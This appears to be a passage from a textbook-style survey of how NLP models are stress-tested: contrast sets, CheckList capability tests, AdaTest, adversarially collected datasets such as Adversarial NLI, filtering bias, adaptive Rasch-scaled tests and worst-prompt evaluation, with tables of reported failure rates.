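### How close the edits come to the worst one

A contrast set gives a lower bound on a model's worst-variant risk, if each variant *x′* has its own gold label *y′*. Let *N(x)* contain every admissible small edit of *x*, along with *x* itself. The contrast set is a part of *N(x)*, so

$$1-\text{consistency} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{(x',y')\in C(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y') \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sup_{(x',y')\in N(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y')$$

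So the parser gets some version, original or edited, of at least 82.7% of the test sentences wrong. The true figure may be higher, because each set has only one edit and nobody looked for the most damaging one. For the same reason, a high consistency score doesn't show that a model is right on every small edit.

The tightness of the bound depends on the editor. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter on average. BERT got 88.3% of the reviews edited by crowd workers right, and a BERT model with the same setup got 84.2% right when experts edited the same reviews. Adding edits by more people to each set can only raise the lower bound, and it makes the test less dependent on one person's idea of what matters.

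GSM-Symbolic has 50 variants of every question, which should make it much more likely to include one close to the worst. But each of its 50 test sets contains one variant of each question, chosen without regard to difficulty, so even the lowest score on any set doesn't measure worst-case performance. A stricter score would count a question as solved only if the model solved all 50 variants. A model with a 95% chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, would then solve fewer than 8% of the questions.

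A program could also search for the numbers in a template that a model most often gets wrong, because it can compute the right answer for any numbers it tries. But Gardner and colleagues point out that a program searching for the worst label-changing edit to ordinary text would have to determine the right answer for each edited text, so it would already need to be able to do the task it was testing.

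## Building a checklist of capabilities

A challenge set probes one suspected weakness, but a team about to release a product usually wants to know whether its model has all the ordinary skills the task needs, such as understanding "not" or ignoring a customer's name. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed a procedure for this, called CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy*. It borrows from software engineering, where testers check what a program does, one behaviour at a time, without reading its code. The tester needs only the model's answers, so the procedure also works on commercial models.

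### Capabilities, test types and templates

The tester first lists the capabilities that the task needs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with, including vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events, fairness, and understanding who did what to whom. The capabilities form the rows of a table, and three types of test form the columns.

A minimum functionality test is a collection of simple examples, each labeled with the correct answer. A sentiment classifier, for instance, should label "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline's routes. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an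 airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The last two types need no gold labels, so they can use any unlabelled text. As Racharak (2025) explains in *Test It Before You Trust It*, these tests check whether a pair of outputs has the expected relation, not whether either output is correct. A classifier that answered "neutral" to everything would pass every invariance test, so the tester also needs minimum functionality tests.

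Most test cases come from templates, as in HANS. A program fills in a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" with every combination of words from the tester's lists. To extend a list, the tester can leave a gap in a sentence and have a language model suggest words for it. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorts by sentiment. The result of each test is a failure rate, the share of cases in which the model doesn't behave as expected.

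### A small example

Suppose a tester wants to check a model that labels restaurant reviews as positive, negative or neutral. A first checklist might have five tests, shown here with invented results:

| Capability | Test type | Example and expected behaviour | Cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Minimum functionality | "The soup was delicious": positive | 100 | 2% |
| Vocabulary | Directional expectation | Add "The waiter was rude": no more positive than before | 200 | 4% |
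| Names | Invariance | Change "Anna" to "Maria": same answer | 200 | 6% |
| Negation | Minimum functionality | "I didn't enjoy the soup": negative | 500 | 20% |
| Order of events | Minimum functionality | "I used to hate this place, but now I love it": positive | 50 | 60% |

The 500 negation cases come from one template, with five ways of negating the verb and 100 dishes. Suppose the model fails every case that uses "can't say I" and no others. Treating the cases as 500 independent observations gives a failure rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.5% to 23.5%. But the dish made no difference, so the tester effectively has five observations, one for each way of negating, and one of them is a failure. If those five were a random sample of all the ways to negate a verb, the interval would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

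Usually the dish matters a little. Let *n* be the number of cases, *m* the number that share each negation phrase, and ρ the correlation between results for cases with the same phrase. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 cases per phrase, 500 cases are worth 5 independent cases when ρ is 1, about 10 when ρ is 0.5, and about 46 when ρ is 0.1. Adding dishes hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 50 independent cases when ρ is 0.1. Adding negation phrases would help, but every case would still have the same sentence structure, so the tester also needs more templates.

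An overall average for the checklist is even harder to interpret. The model fails 14.5% of all cases, but its average failure rate is 18.4% across the five tests and 22.3% across the four capabilities. If the tester added three more vocabulary tests and the model failed 3% of the cases in each, the average across tests would fall to 12.6% even though the model had not changed. A report should therefore give the failure rate for each test.

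### Failure rates of real models

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests in November 2019 on sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple positive or negative sentences | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
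| Change a location (invariance) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase (directional) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| An opinion that has changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "This aircraft is not private" (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

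The published tests are a selection with high failure rates, so they don't show how the models did on a typical test. The film-review data had no neutral label, which explains why BERT and RoBERTa did so badly on neutral sentences. They beat the commercial models on almost all the other tests. The models are now old, and Gupta and colleagues have since run CheckList tests on newer ones.

BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contain a negation, so grouping the ordinary test data by negation would not have revealed their failures on simple negated sentences. Real reviews often contain other clues to the sentiment, which a template can leave out.

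A low failure rate can also be misleading, because in many minimum functionality tests every example has the same right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether models could tell if two questions were duplicates. In one test, negation changes the meaning, so a question about becoming "a biased person" and a question about becoming one "who is not biased" are not duplicates. RoBERTa never failed this test. In another, the negation cancels an antonym, so questions about becoming "a positive person" and one "who is not negative" are duplicates. RoBERTa failed this test 88.6% of the time, probably because it had learned to answer "not duplicates" whenever one question contained a negation. BERT answered "duplicates" for 18.6% of the pairs in the first test and 18.4% in the second, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds of pairs. Testers should pair each test with one that needs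 the opposite answer, as McCoy and colleagues did in HANS.

### Does the checklist help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, they spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment model, who already had tests for problems such as negation. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. The team found many bugs they had not known about and added ideas that the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou". The study had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code, so some of the benefit may have come from the experts' attention.

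The second study was a controlled comparison. Eighteen people with experience in NLP had two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions, using only minimum functionality tests. The researchers divided them into three equal groups:

| Help given | Tests written | Cases per test | Capabilities tested | Bugs worth investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
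| List and template tools | 13.5 | 198.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but another rater's totals were nearly identical. The list accounts for most of the improvement. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs per person, a difference that could be chance with six people in a group. But Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people without templates sometimes tested the right concept and missed a bug because they tried too few variations.

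### How much depends on the writer

In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (2021), Bhatt, Jain and colleagues used CheckList to test an in-house detector of offensive content. Five people independently wrote 18 to 25 templates each from the same written guidelines. The detector failed 38.0%, 20.1%, 28.2%, 26.4% and 34.1% of the test cases in the five sets. Each figure is an average weighted by the number of cases, so the differences partly reflect how many cases each writer produced for each capability.

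But the results also differ within a single capability. The model failed 2.6% of the negation cases in one set, 18.3% in another, and between 32% and 46% in a third, depending on the kind of negation. A failure rate for "negation" therefore reflects how one writer chose to test it. Writing a set took between half a day and two days, so hiring a second writer is a fairly cheap way to check how much the result depends on the first.

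Testers also have to decide which tests to run first. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) introduced *Robustness Gym*, a tool that combines template tests, existing test sets, tests on subpopulations of a dataset, automatic edits and adversarial attacks. They recommend subpopulation tests when computing power is limited, because testers can reuse the model's existing predictions.

In a three-hour session with a member of Salesforce's sentiment team, researchers tested 172 subpopulations and found 12 on which performance was significantly worse, by up to 18%. Some of the 12 may be false alarms, since 172 comparisons with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each would produce about nine.

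### Writing tests with a language model

People can judge whether a test makes sense faster than they can write one. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a tool that uses this difference. The user starts with a few tests on a topic. A language model, GPT-3 in the paper's experiments, uses about seven of them as examples to write 25 to 150 more. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and lists the failures and near-failures first. The user keeps the valid ones, which serve as examples for the next round.

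The user can start from tests that the model passes and move towards failures. One user began with "This is not good", and a sentiment classifier put the probability that it was positive at 0. The probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten people with a background in machine learning or NLP each had eight-minute sessions with AdaTest and with CheckList. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, and did worse with it in only one of 80 combinations of person and task. Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political comments that a moderation model labeled as toxic. They found about ten times as many such comments per minute with AdaTest as with an interface that showed the model's answer while they typed. They always used AdaTest second, but Ribeiro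 and Lundberg estimate that practice explains at most a factor of 2.5.

Human judgement still limits these tests. When participants wrote comments on behalf of the opposing political side, independent raters from that side accepted them half as often as comments written by its own members. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version of the tool that lets users answer "Not sure" when they judge an output.

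### Testing prompts for newer models

Researchers now apply similar tests to the prompts of general-purpose language models. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as "write at least 400 words", into 541 groups of ten related prompts. Some prompts reword the original, some add a further instruction, and others change the requirement itself. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions but got all ten prompts right in about 78% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. If it made mistakes independently at the original rate, it would get all ten right in only 66% of the groups, so the drop alone does not show that GPT-5 is sensitive to wording.

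An invariance test is valid only if the change preserves the meaning, which is hard to guarantee in medicine. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" score as similar on the usual measures of text similarity. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore kept a reworded question only if a natural language inference (NLI) model judged that it and the original entailed each other. A second language model and a clinical expert then checked the results. The expert matters because NLI models can also mishandle negation. Alkaeed and colleagues found that, across 16 open models, medical specialisation did not consistently make answers more stable.

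In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) rewrote clinical cases to include distractions, emotional language or contradictions. In one case, a patient with signs of alcohol-related liver damage denied drinking. On cases with contradictions like this, GPT-5 reversed 27.3% of its correct answers and DeepSeek reversed 5.9%.

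Shen and colleagues also argue that a compressed version of the Qwen model had low reversal rates only because it had lost the ability to process the cases. A model can be stable for that reason, but their evidence is mixed. When judging urgency, the compressed model was right in 39 of 40 plain cases and reversed only one of those answers, so inability does not explain its stability on that task. Its poor scores came from a different task, extracting information, and the measure also penalised long answers.

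### What a pass leaves open

A checklist can show that a model lacks a named skill, and its highest failure rate, like the error rate on any admissible test, is a lower bound on worst-case risk. A low failure rate is weak evidence about sentences that don't fit the test's template. In the original CheckList tests, Microsoft's sentiment classifier failed 4% of a set that included clearly positive sentences and 0% of the negated positive sentences. AdaTest users later found many failures on both topics. The classifier labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. It classified "I will not be coming back" correctly, but labelled the sentence positive when the writer added that they could surely find a better place.

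The fairness tests had the same gap. The commercial models had all passed simple tests such as "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this did not prove the models fair. Starting from similar passing tests, AdaTest soon produced "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's model labelled negative. These searches show that failures exist, but not how common they are, because users keep the sentences the model does badly on.

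A checklist can also miss errors that arise from combinations of skills. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a tester who fills in the table row by row may test none of them. In a question-answering test, BERT was told that one person was not a doctor and another was. It wrongly picked the first person as the doctor 89.1% of the time when the first was a man and the second a woman, but only 3.2% of the time when the genders were reversed. A test of negation with one set of names, or a test of gender without negation, could have missed the difference.

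Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList is not directly suitable for worst-case security problems. But its templates can produce some sentences that a search limited to word substitutions cannot. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) note that a model may handle every synonym substitution in "the movie was good" and still misread "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing linguistic rules such as negation, and call a model robust to a rule if its average accuracy on the resulting sentences is no more than slightly below its usual accuracy. This covers more kinds of language than word substitution, but the average can be high even if the model always fails on a particular sentence.

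### Can developers repair what they find?

Defenders of simple tests reply that the tests are meant to find faults that developers can understand and fix. If a model fails on "The food is not poor", its developers know what to work on, but they may not if it fails on an odd string of words found by an automatic search. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) adds that the tests are a form of labelled data, so developers can train models on them.

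However, training on templates can cause new faults. When Ribeiro and Lundberg trained RoBERTa on CheckList examples from topics it had failed, it often began to fail on other topics. With AdaTest, they instead alternated between retraining the model and searching for new failures until failures became hard to find. In the vast majority of cases, this fixed the topics without breaking others. On PAWS, a separate test of paraphrases with similar wording, training on six topics with CheckList data lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 32.9%, while AdaTest data raised it to 53.8%. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by less than a percentage point with either method.

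Bhatt and colleagues had more success with templates. After they retrained the offensive-content detector on one writer's examples, its failure rate fell from 28.2% to 5.7% on a second writer's set and from 26.4% to 18.8% on a third's. But they had asked the writers for offensive sentences only, so a model that flagged everything would have passed. Precision on the ordinary test, the share of flagged texts that were offensive, stayed at about 80%, which rules out a general increase in false alarms. The detector might still have learned to flag harmless sentences that resemble the templates. Checking this would require harmless sentences with the same structure.

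## Collecting examples that defeat a particular model

AdaTest's users find failures quickly because they see the model's answers and can build on inputs that almost made it fail. Researchers have used the same feedback to build whole datasets, either by having people write examples until the model makes a mistake or by using an algorithm to remove the existing examples that a model easily gets right.

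### Writing until the model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected NLI data over three rounds. They gave each crowd worker a short passage as the premise and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.

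One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This sentence follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral". Other workers then checked the writer's label. At least two people had to confirm it, and the writer earned a bonus if they did.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the collected examples and had workers try to fool it. They used BERT in the first round. In the other two, they used a group of RoBERTa models and picked one at random for each attempt so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single training run.

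| Round | Model attacked | Errors before checking | Confirmed errors | Average attempts | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | RoBERTa, retrained | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 5.6 minutes |

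The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, while the third added news, fiction, debates and instructions. The last row is therefore the fairest comparison with the earlier rounds, and it shows that the model became harder to fool. Retraining doesn't explain all of the improvement, because RoBERTa was already a stronger model than BERT. The number of attempts also rose partly because workers were allowed more.

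Checking the apparent errors became more important as the models improved. People confirmed 62% of them in the first round but only about half in the next two. Without these checks, many of the "failures" in the later test sets would have had wrong or disputed labels.

Dynabench, a platform from 2021, lets researchers collect data in this way continuously. Bartolo and colleagues had already applied the method to question answering in 2020, with separate sets of questions written against BERT, RoBERTa and an older model called BiDAF. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested three models on these questions after training them on ordinary ones. The scores are F1:

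| Model tested | Questions written against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.4 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 34.3 | 24.2 | 17.4 |
| RoBERTa | 50.4 | 37.0 | 25.0 |

Questions written against a stronger model were harder for all three models, so the writers were finding more than quirks of the model they targeted. But RoBERTa's lead over ELECTRA fell from 16.1 points on the first set to 7.6 on the set written against RoBERTa.

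### Filtering out the easy examples

Filtering takes less work because nobody has to write examples against a live model. In SWAG, a 2018 test of common sense, the task is to choose which of four endings best continues a description. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, gives an example in which one man is throwing darts at a target. The correct ending is that another man "throws a dart at the target board". In one wrong ending, he "comes running in and shoots an arrow at a target". A program generated the wrong endings, and the builders used a model to filter out items that were too easy. HellaSwag, from 2019, repeated the process with stronger models. People also need to check such items, since another wrong ending, "throws darts at a disk", is hard to rule out.

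AFLite, a more general algorithm, works on any classification dataset with enough examples. It uses a language model to turn each example into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers, each on a random part of the data, and uses each one to predict the labels of the rest. An example's predictability score is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. AFLite removes the examples that score above a threshold and repeats the process on the remaining ones until a round removes only a few.

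The algorithm therefore looks for examples whose labels are hard to predict from the model's internal numbers, rather than examples that the full model gets wrong, though the two groups are usually much the same.

### How close this comes to the worst case

Someone writing a challenge set has to guess where a model is weak. If they can see the model's answers, they can drop a wrong guess after one attempt and follow up a promising one, so the examples they collect are closer to an adversarial input distribution. The original BERT model scored 0% on the first-round test set of Adversarial NLI because Nie and colleagues included only examples that the model was confirmed to have gotten wrong.

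Any model scores 0% on a collection of its own mistakes, so that 0% doesn't measure anything. The procedure does show which mistakes people can find and how long it takes them.

These findings apply mainly to the model the workers attacked. Here is how three models did on each round's test set after training on data from all three rounds:

| Model | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) | MultiNLI |
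|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on the examples written against BERT, but by less than one point on those written against RoBERTa in rounds two and three. XLNet does worse than RoBERTa on MultiNLI but better in both of those rounds, although its lead in round two is small enough to be chance.

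The results also depend on who wrote the examples. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers for the test set, so no model trained on their writing. Before training on any Adversarial NLI data, RoBERTa scored about the same on these workers' examples (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). After training, it scored 49.7% on their examples and 53.7% overall. This gap suggests the model had learned a little about how the other workers write, though Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible.

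Writers also favour certain tricks. Nie and colleagues sorted 500 examples from each round by the kind of reasoning involved and found that 38% of those in the first round relied on numbers, often dates or ages. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later labelled all three development sets by hand in more detail (*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, 2020), so testers can report a model's score for each type of inference.

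Writers were rewarded for any error, so they had no reason to look for every kind. Training on the data they produced mostly helped with the weaknesses they had attacked. RoBERTa's score on Naik and colleagues' numerical reasoning test rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, while its scores on the negation and word-overlap tests hardly changed.

Finally, the results depend on the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of producing a genuine error, ten attempts would find at least one error 57% of the time, and 50 attempts would 98% of the time. A confirmed error rate of 8% per attempt is therefore compatible with a worst-variant risk near 100%, if the admissible variants are all the hypotheses a person could write about a passage. Automatic edits allow many more attempts, but they usually cover a narrower range of changes than people come up with.

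### Bias against the model used for collection

A dataset built from one model's mistakes is biased against that model. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 examples right and share 40 of their 100 mistakes. On a test made of A's mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. On a test made of B's mistakes, the scores are reversed. The models are equally accurate on the original examples, so the difference comes entirely from whose mistakes the tester selected.

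Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 models and four datasets, two for NLI and two for common-sense questions. They used each model in turn to filter the test data with AFLite, then tested all 18 on the remaining examples. The tested models were trained separately from the copies used for filtering.

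Filtering with stronger models lowered every model's score. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with a large version of DeBERTa. Models also ranked lower on data they had been used to filter. All but the weakest, which already ranked at the bottom, dropped several places, and none rose. Because the tested copy was trained separately from the one used for filtering, this bias must come from the underlying language model rather than from a single training run.

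The rankings also changed with the choice of filter even when Phang and colleagues left out cases where a model was tested on data it had been used to filter. Part of this change is probably noise. On the hardest MultiNLI sets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were roughly half a point apart on average. On a test of 1,000 examples, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so such a test can't rank the models reliably even if the filter favours none of them.

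Even a neutral filter would leave another problem. Five people had labelled each NLI example, and the stronger the filtering model, the less they agreed about the examples that remained after filtering. Some of those examples may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, but the comparison between models still depends on the examples with the most disputed answers. Phang and colleagues note that filtering with several models might reduce the bias against any one of them, but would not solve this problem. They suggest collecting more labels for contested examples and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers are distributed.

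There is less evidence on examples written by people, because few such datasets exist. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa, when trained only on ordinary NLI data, scored well below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI written to fool it, while most other models scored near chance. They recommend testing a range of models and never judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

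### Does selecting for failure distort the test?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using this approach to measure ability. Selecting examples because models fail on them guarantees low scores but distorts what the benchmark measures. A test of reading should cover the skills that reading needs, including those that current models already have. Writers who are paid only when the model fails will avoid those skills and may drift towards odd or unnatural examples.

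Kaushik and colleagues showed this happening in a question-answering study. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with no model present, to fool BERT, or to fool ELECTRA. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and received the same basic pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model. Because the assignment was random, systematic differences between the groups' questions come from the presence of the model.

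The table compares three question sets, each with about 11,300 training questions and 1,130 development questions. The last two columns show how often BERT, after training on each set, gave exactly the right answer on two outside datasets.

| How workers wrote the questions | "When" questions | "Who" questions | Score on SQuAD | Score on biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 148 | 220 | 56.4% | 35.1% |
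| Against BERT, whether or not they fooled it | 103 | 182 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Against BERT, only those that fooled it | 50 | 159 | 42.6% | 23.5% |

Workers stopped asking about dates, probably because BERT was good at finding them. Keeping only the questions that BERT answered incorrectly removed still more questions about dates. One worker, despite instructions not to ask about the structure of the passage, asked which number in it was "one digit less than the largest number".

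Training on these questions helped mainly with other questions of the same kind. RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher on Bartolo and colleagues' sets after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On 12 outside datasets, however, training on ordinary questions usually worked better, and for BERT it was significantly better on nine. The main exception was DROP, whose questions were also written to defeat a model and require the kind of arithmetic with which workers had fooled BERT.

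One reply to Bowman and Dahl is that a single round is too short. If developers keep retraining the model, old tricks stop working and writers have to find new ones, so the data should become more varied over time. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 20 rounds of NLI collection on just ten passages. One group of workers wrote without a model, another wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model retrained after every round. To compare the results, eight researchers wrote about 1,000 test examples on the same passages without a model.

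After the first four rounds, training on the ordinary examples gave the best results, but by round 20 the model trained on the third group's examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. The third group's model scored 84.4%, against 93.2% for people. The third group's examples also contained more distinct word pairs (25,600 against 23,300) and were less alike. They cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value.

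This answers the worry about variety, at least for a long process on a narrow set of texts, but it doesn't show that the advantage extends to other texts. On both HANS and a MultiNLI test set, all the models did about equally well, including the one trained on none of the new examples. The question-answering study also found that adversarial data brought no general benefit on outside datasets.

Another reply is that a test can be useful without being a fair measure of ability. A developer who wants to find and fix failures benefits from a collection of them, even if it leaves out everything the model does well. Bowman and Dahl's objection applies when someone uses the same collection to rank models or estimate how well they understand language.

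### How these tests age

Nie and colleagues expected models to eventually do well on their dataset and proposed collecting a new round of examples whenever that happened. By 2021, in tests by Phang and colleagues, the largest DeBERTa models already scored above chance on the later rounds without training on any of the dataset.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, is a more recent case. Its builders screened the questions against leading models, so the low early scores were partly a result of that selection. The best score on the text-only questions was 13.4% in early 2025 and 61.4% by September 2026. The early score showed that experts could write questions beyond the models of the time, but it was a poor guide to what models would find difficult a year and a half later. Anyone who quotes a score on such a test should give its date and name the models used for screening.

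New rounds of collection keep a test difficult, but they make scores hard to compare over time. A model that scores 45% on this year's questions may be better than one that scored 60% on last year's.

### Tests that adapt to each model

One solution is to give each model different questions and put the results on a common scale. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose doing this with questions that a model gets right about half the time. They use the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

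$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is three units higher, the chance is 95%. The information an answer gives about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. That is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and less than 0.05 when *p* is 95%, so one well-matched question gives about as much information as five very easy ones.

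Earlier adaptive tests choose such questions from an existing pool. Fluid Benchmarking, from 2025, estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 102 models and needed a fiftieth of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. A fixed pool still fails when every question in it is too easy or too hard for a new model. Wang and colleagues therefore add a search that writes new questions. It makes a plain request harder by adding complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection. It adds more if the model usually passes and uses fewer if the model usually fails. Nine reference models then answer the new questions so that the questions can be placed on the scale.

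They tried this on four skills, including refusing harmful requests and not giving in to a user who pushes a wrong answer. Testing five new models gave 20 combinations of model and skill, and seven fell outside the range of the reference models. For one model's refusals, the first quick estimate of ability was 4.91, and adding 47 new questions lowered it to 3.12. That change would lower the predicted chance of correctly refusing a request with a difficulty of 3 from 87% to 53%.

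The common scale assumes that a question is equally difficult for every model, apart from differences in the models' overall ability. The bias that Phang and colleagues found casts doubt on this assumption because it shows that models have weaknesses of their own. Wang and colleagues' checks partly support the assumption. Leaving out one reference model barely changed the order of the questions by difficulty, but it shifted the typical difficulty estimate 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as chance alone would.

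This kind of test is also a poor way to look for the worst case. The search gives the highest reward to questions the model passes half the time and none to questions it fails every time, which are the ones an attacker would want most.

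## Searching automatically for failures, and proving there are none

To find the worst case, testers search automatically for the inputs an attacker would want, keeping those the model does worst on. The simplest search runs the model on several wordings of the same request and records the lowest score. More complex searches edit a text word by word until the model's answer changes. Any search can miss the worst input, but for some models and some kinds of edit, testers can prove that no failure exists.

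### The worst of several wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took everyday requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request and corrected them by hand. A version of GPT-4 then compared the tested model's answers with its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better, so a score of 50 means the two were equally good. For each request, the researchers recorded the lowest and highest scores among the eleven wordings, then averaged each over all requests.

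| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |

These models are now old, but the study shows how hard it is to guess the worst wording in advance. The same wording was worst for all three Llama-2 models, which differed in size, in only 2% of requests, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. When the models were asked to choose between their own best and worst wordings, they picked the better one 50–59% of the time, little better than chance.

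Part of the gap between the average and the worst score may come from noise in the judge's scores, since picking the lowest of eleven exaggerates the gap. A tester can check this by generating a new answer to the lowest-scoring wording and having a different judge score it.

### The size of the pool

A worst-of-several score also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. If each wording fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* wordings fails is

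$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table shows this chance for *p* = 5% and the worst score Cao and colleagues measured for Llama-2-70B with pools of different sizes.

| Wordings tried | Chance of a failure, at 5% each | Llama-2-70B's worst score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29.2 |
| 2 | 10% | 21.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 14.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 9.9 |
| 11 | 43% | 9.4 |

If failures are independent, a model that fails 5% of the time on any one wording will fail on at least one of ten wordings 40% of the time. Cao and colleagues chose ten paraphrases because the scores level off, but the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by half a point. A worst-prompt result means little without the number of wordings tested, and two results are comparable only if their sets of wordings are the same size and were produced in the same way.

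On real questions, failures on different paraphrases of the same question are not independent. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to paraphrase factual questions, then tested eight other models on questions they had answered correctly in the original wording. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight, got 9.8% of one set of questions wrong when each was paraphrased once, and 25.3% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. If failures were independent, the second figure would have been about 40%. The model probably fails easily on some questions and answers others correctly in almost any wording, so more paraphrases of the latter rarely produce an error.

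Yu and colleagues started only from questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. The 9.8% is therefore not a drop in overall accuracy, because it leaves out questions that a paraphrase would have helped GPT-5 answer.

### Training a model to find bad wordings

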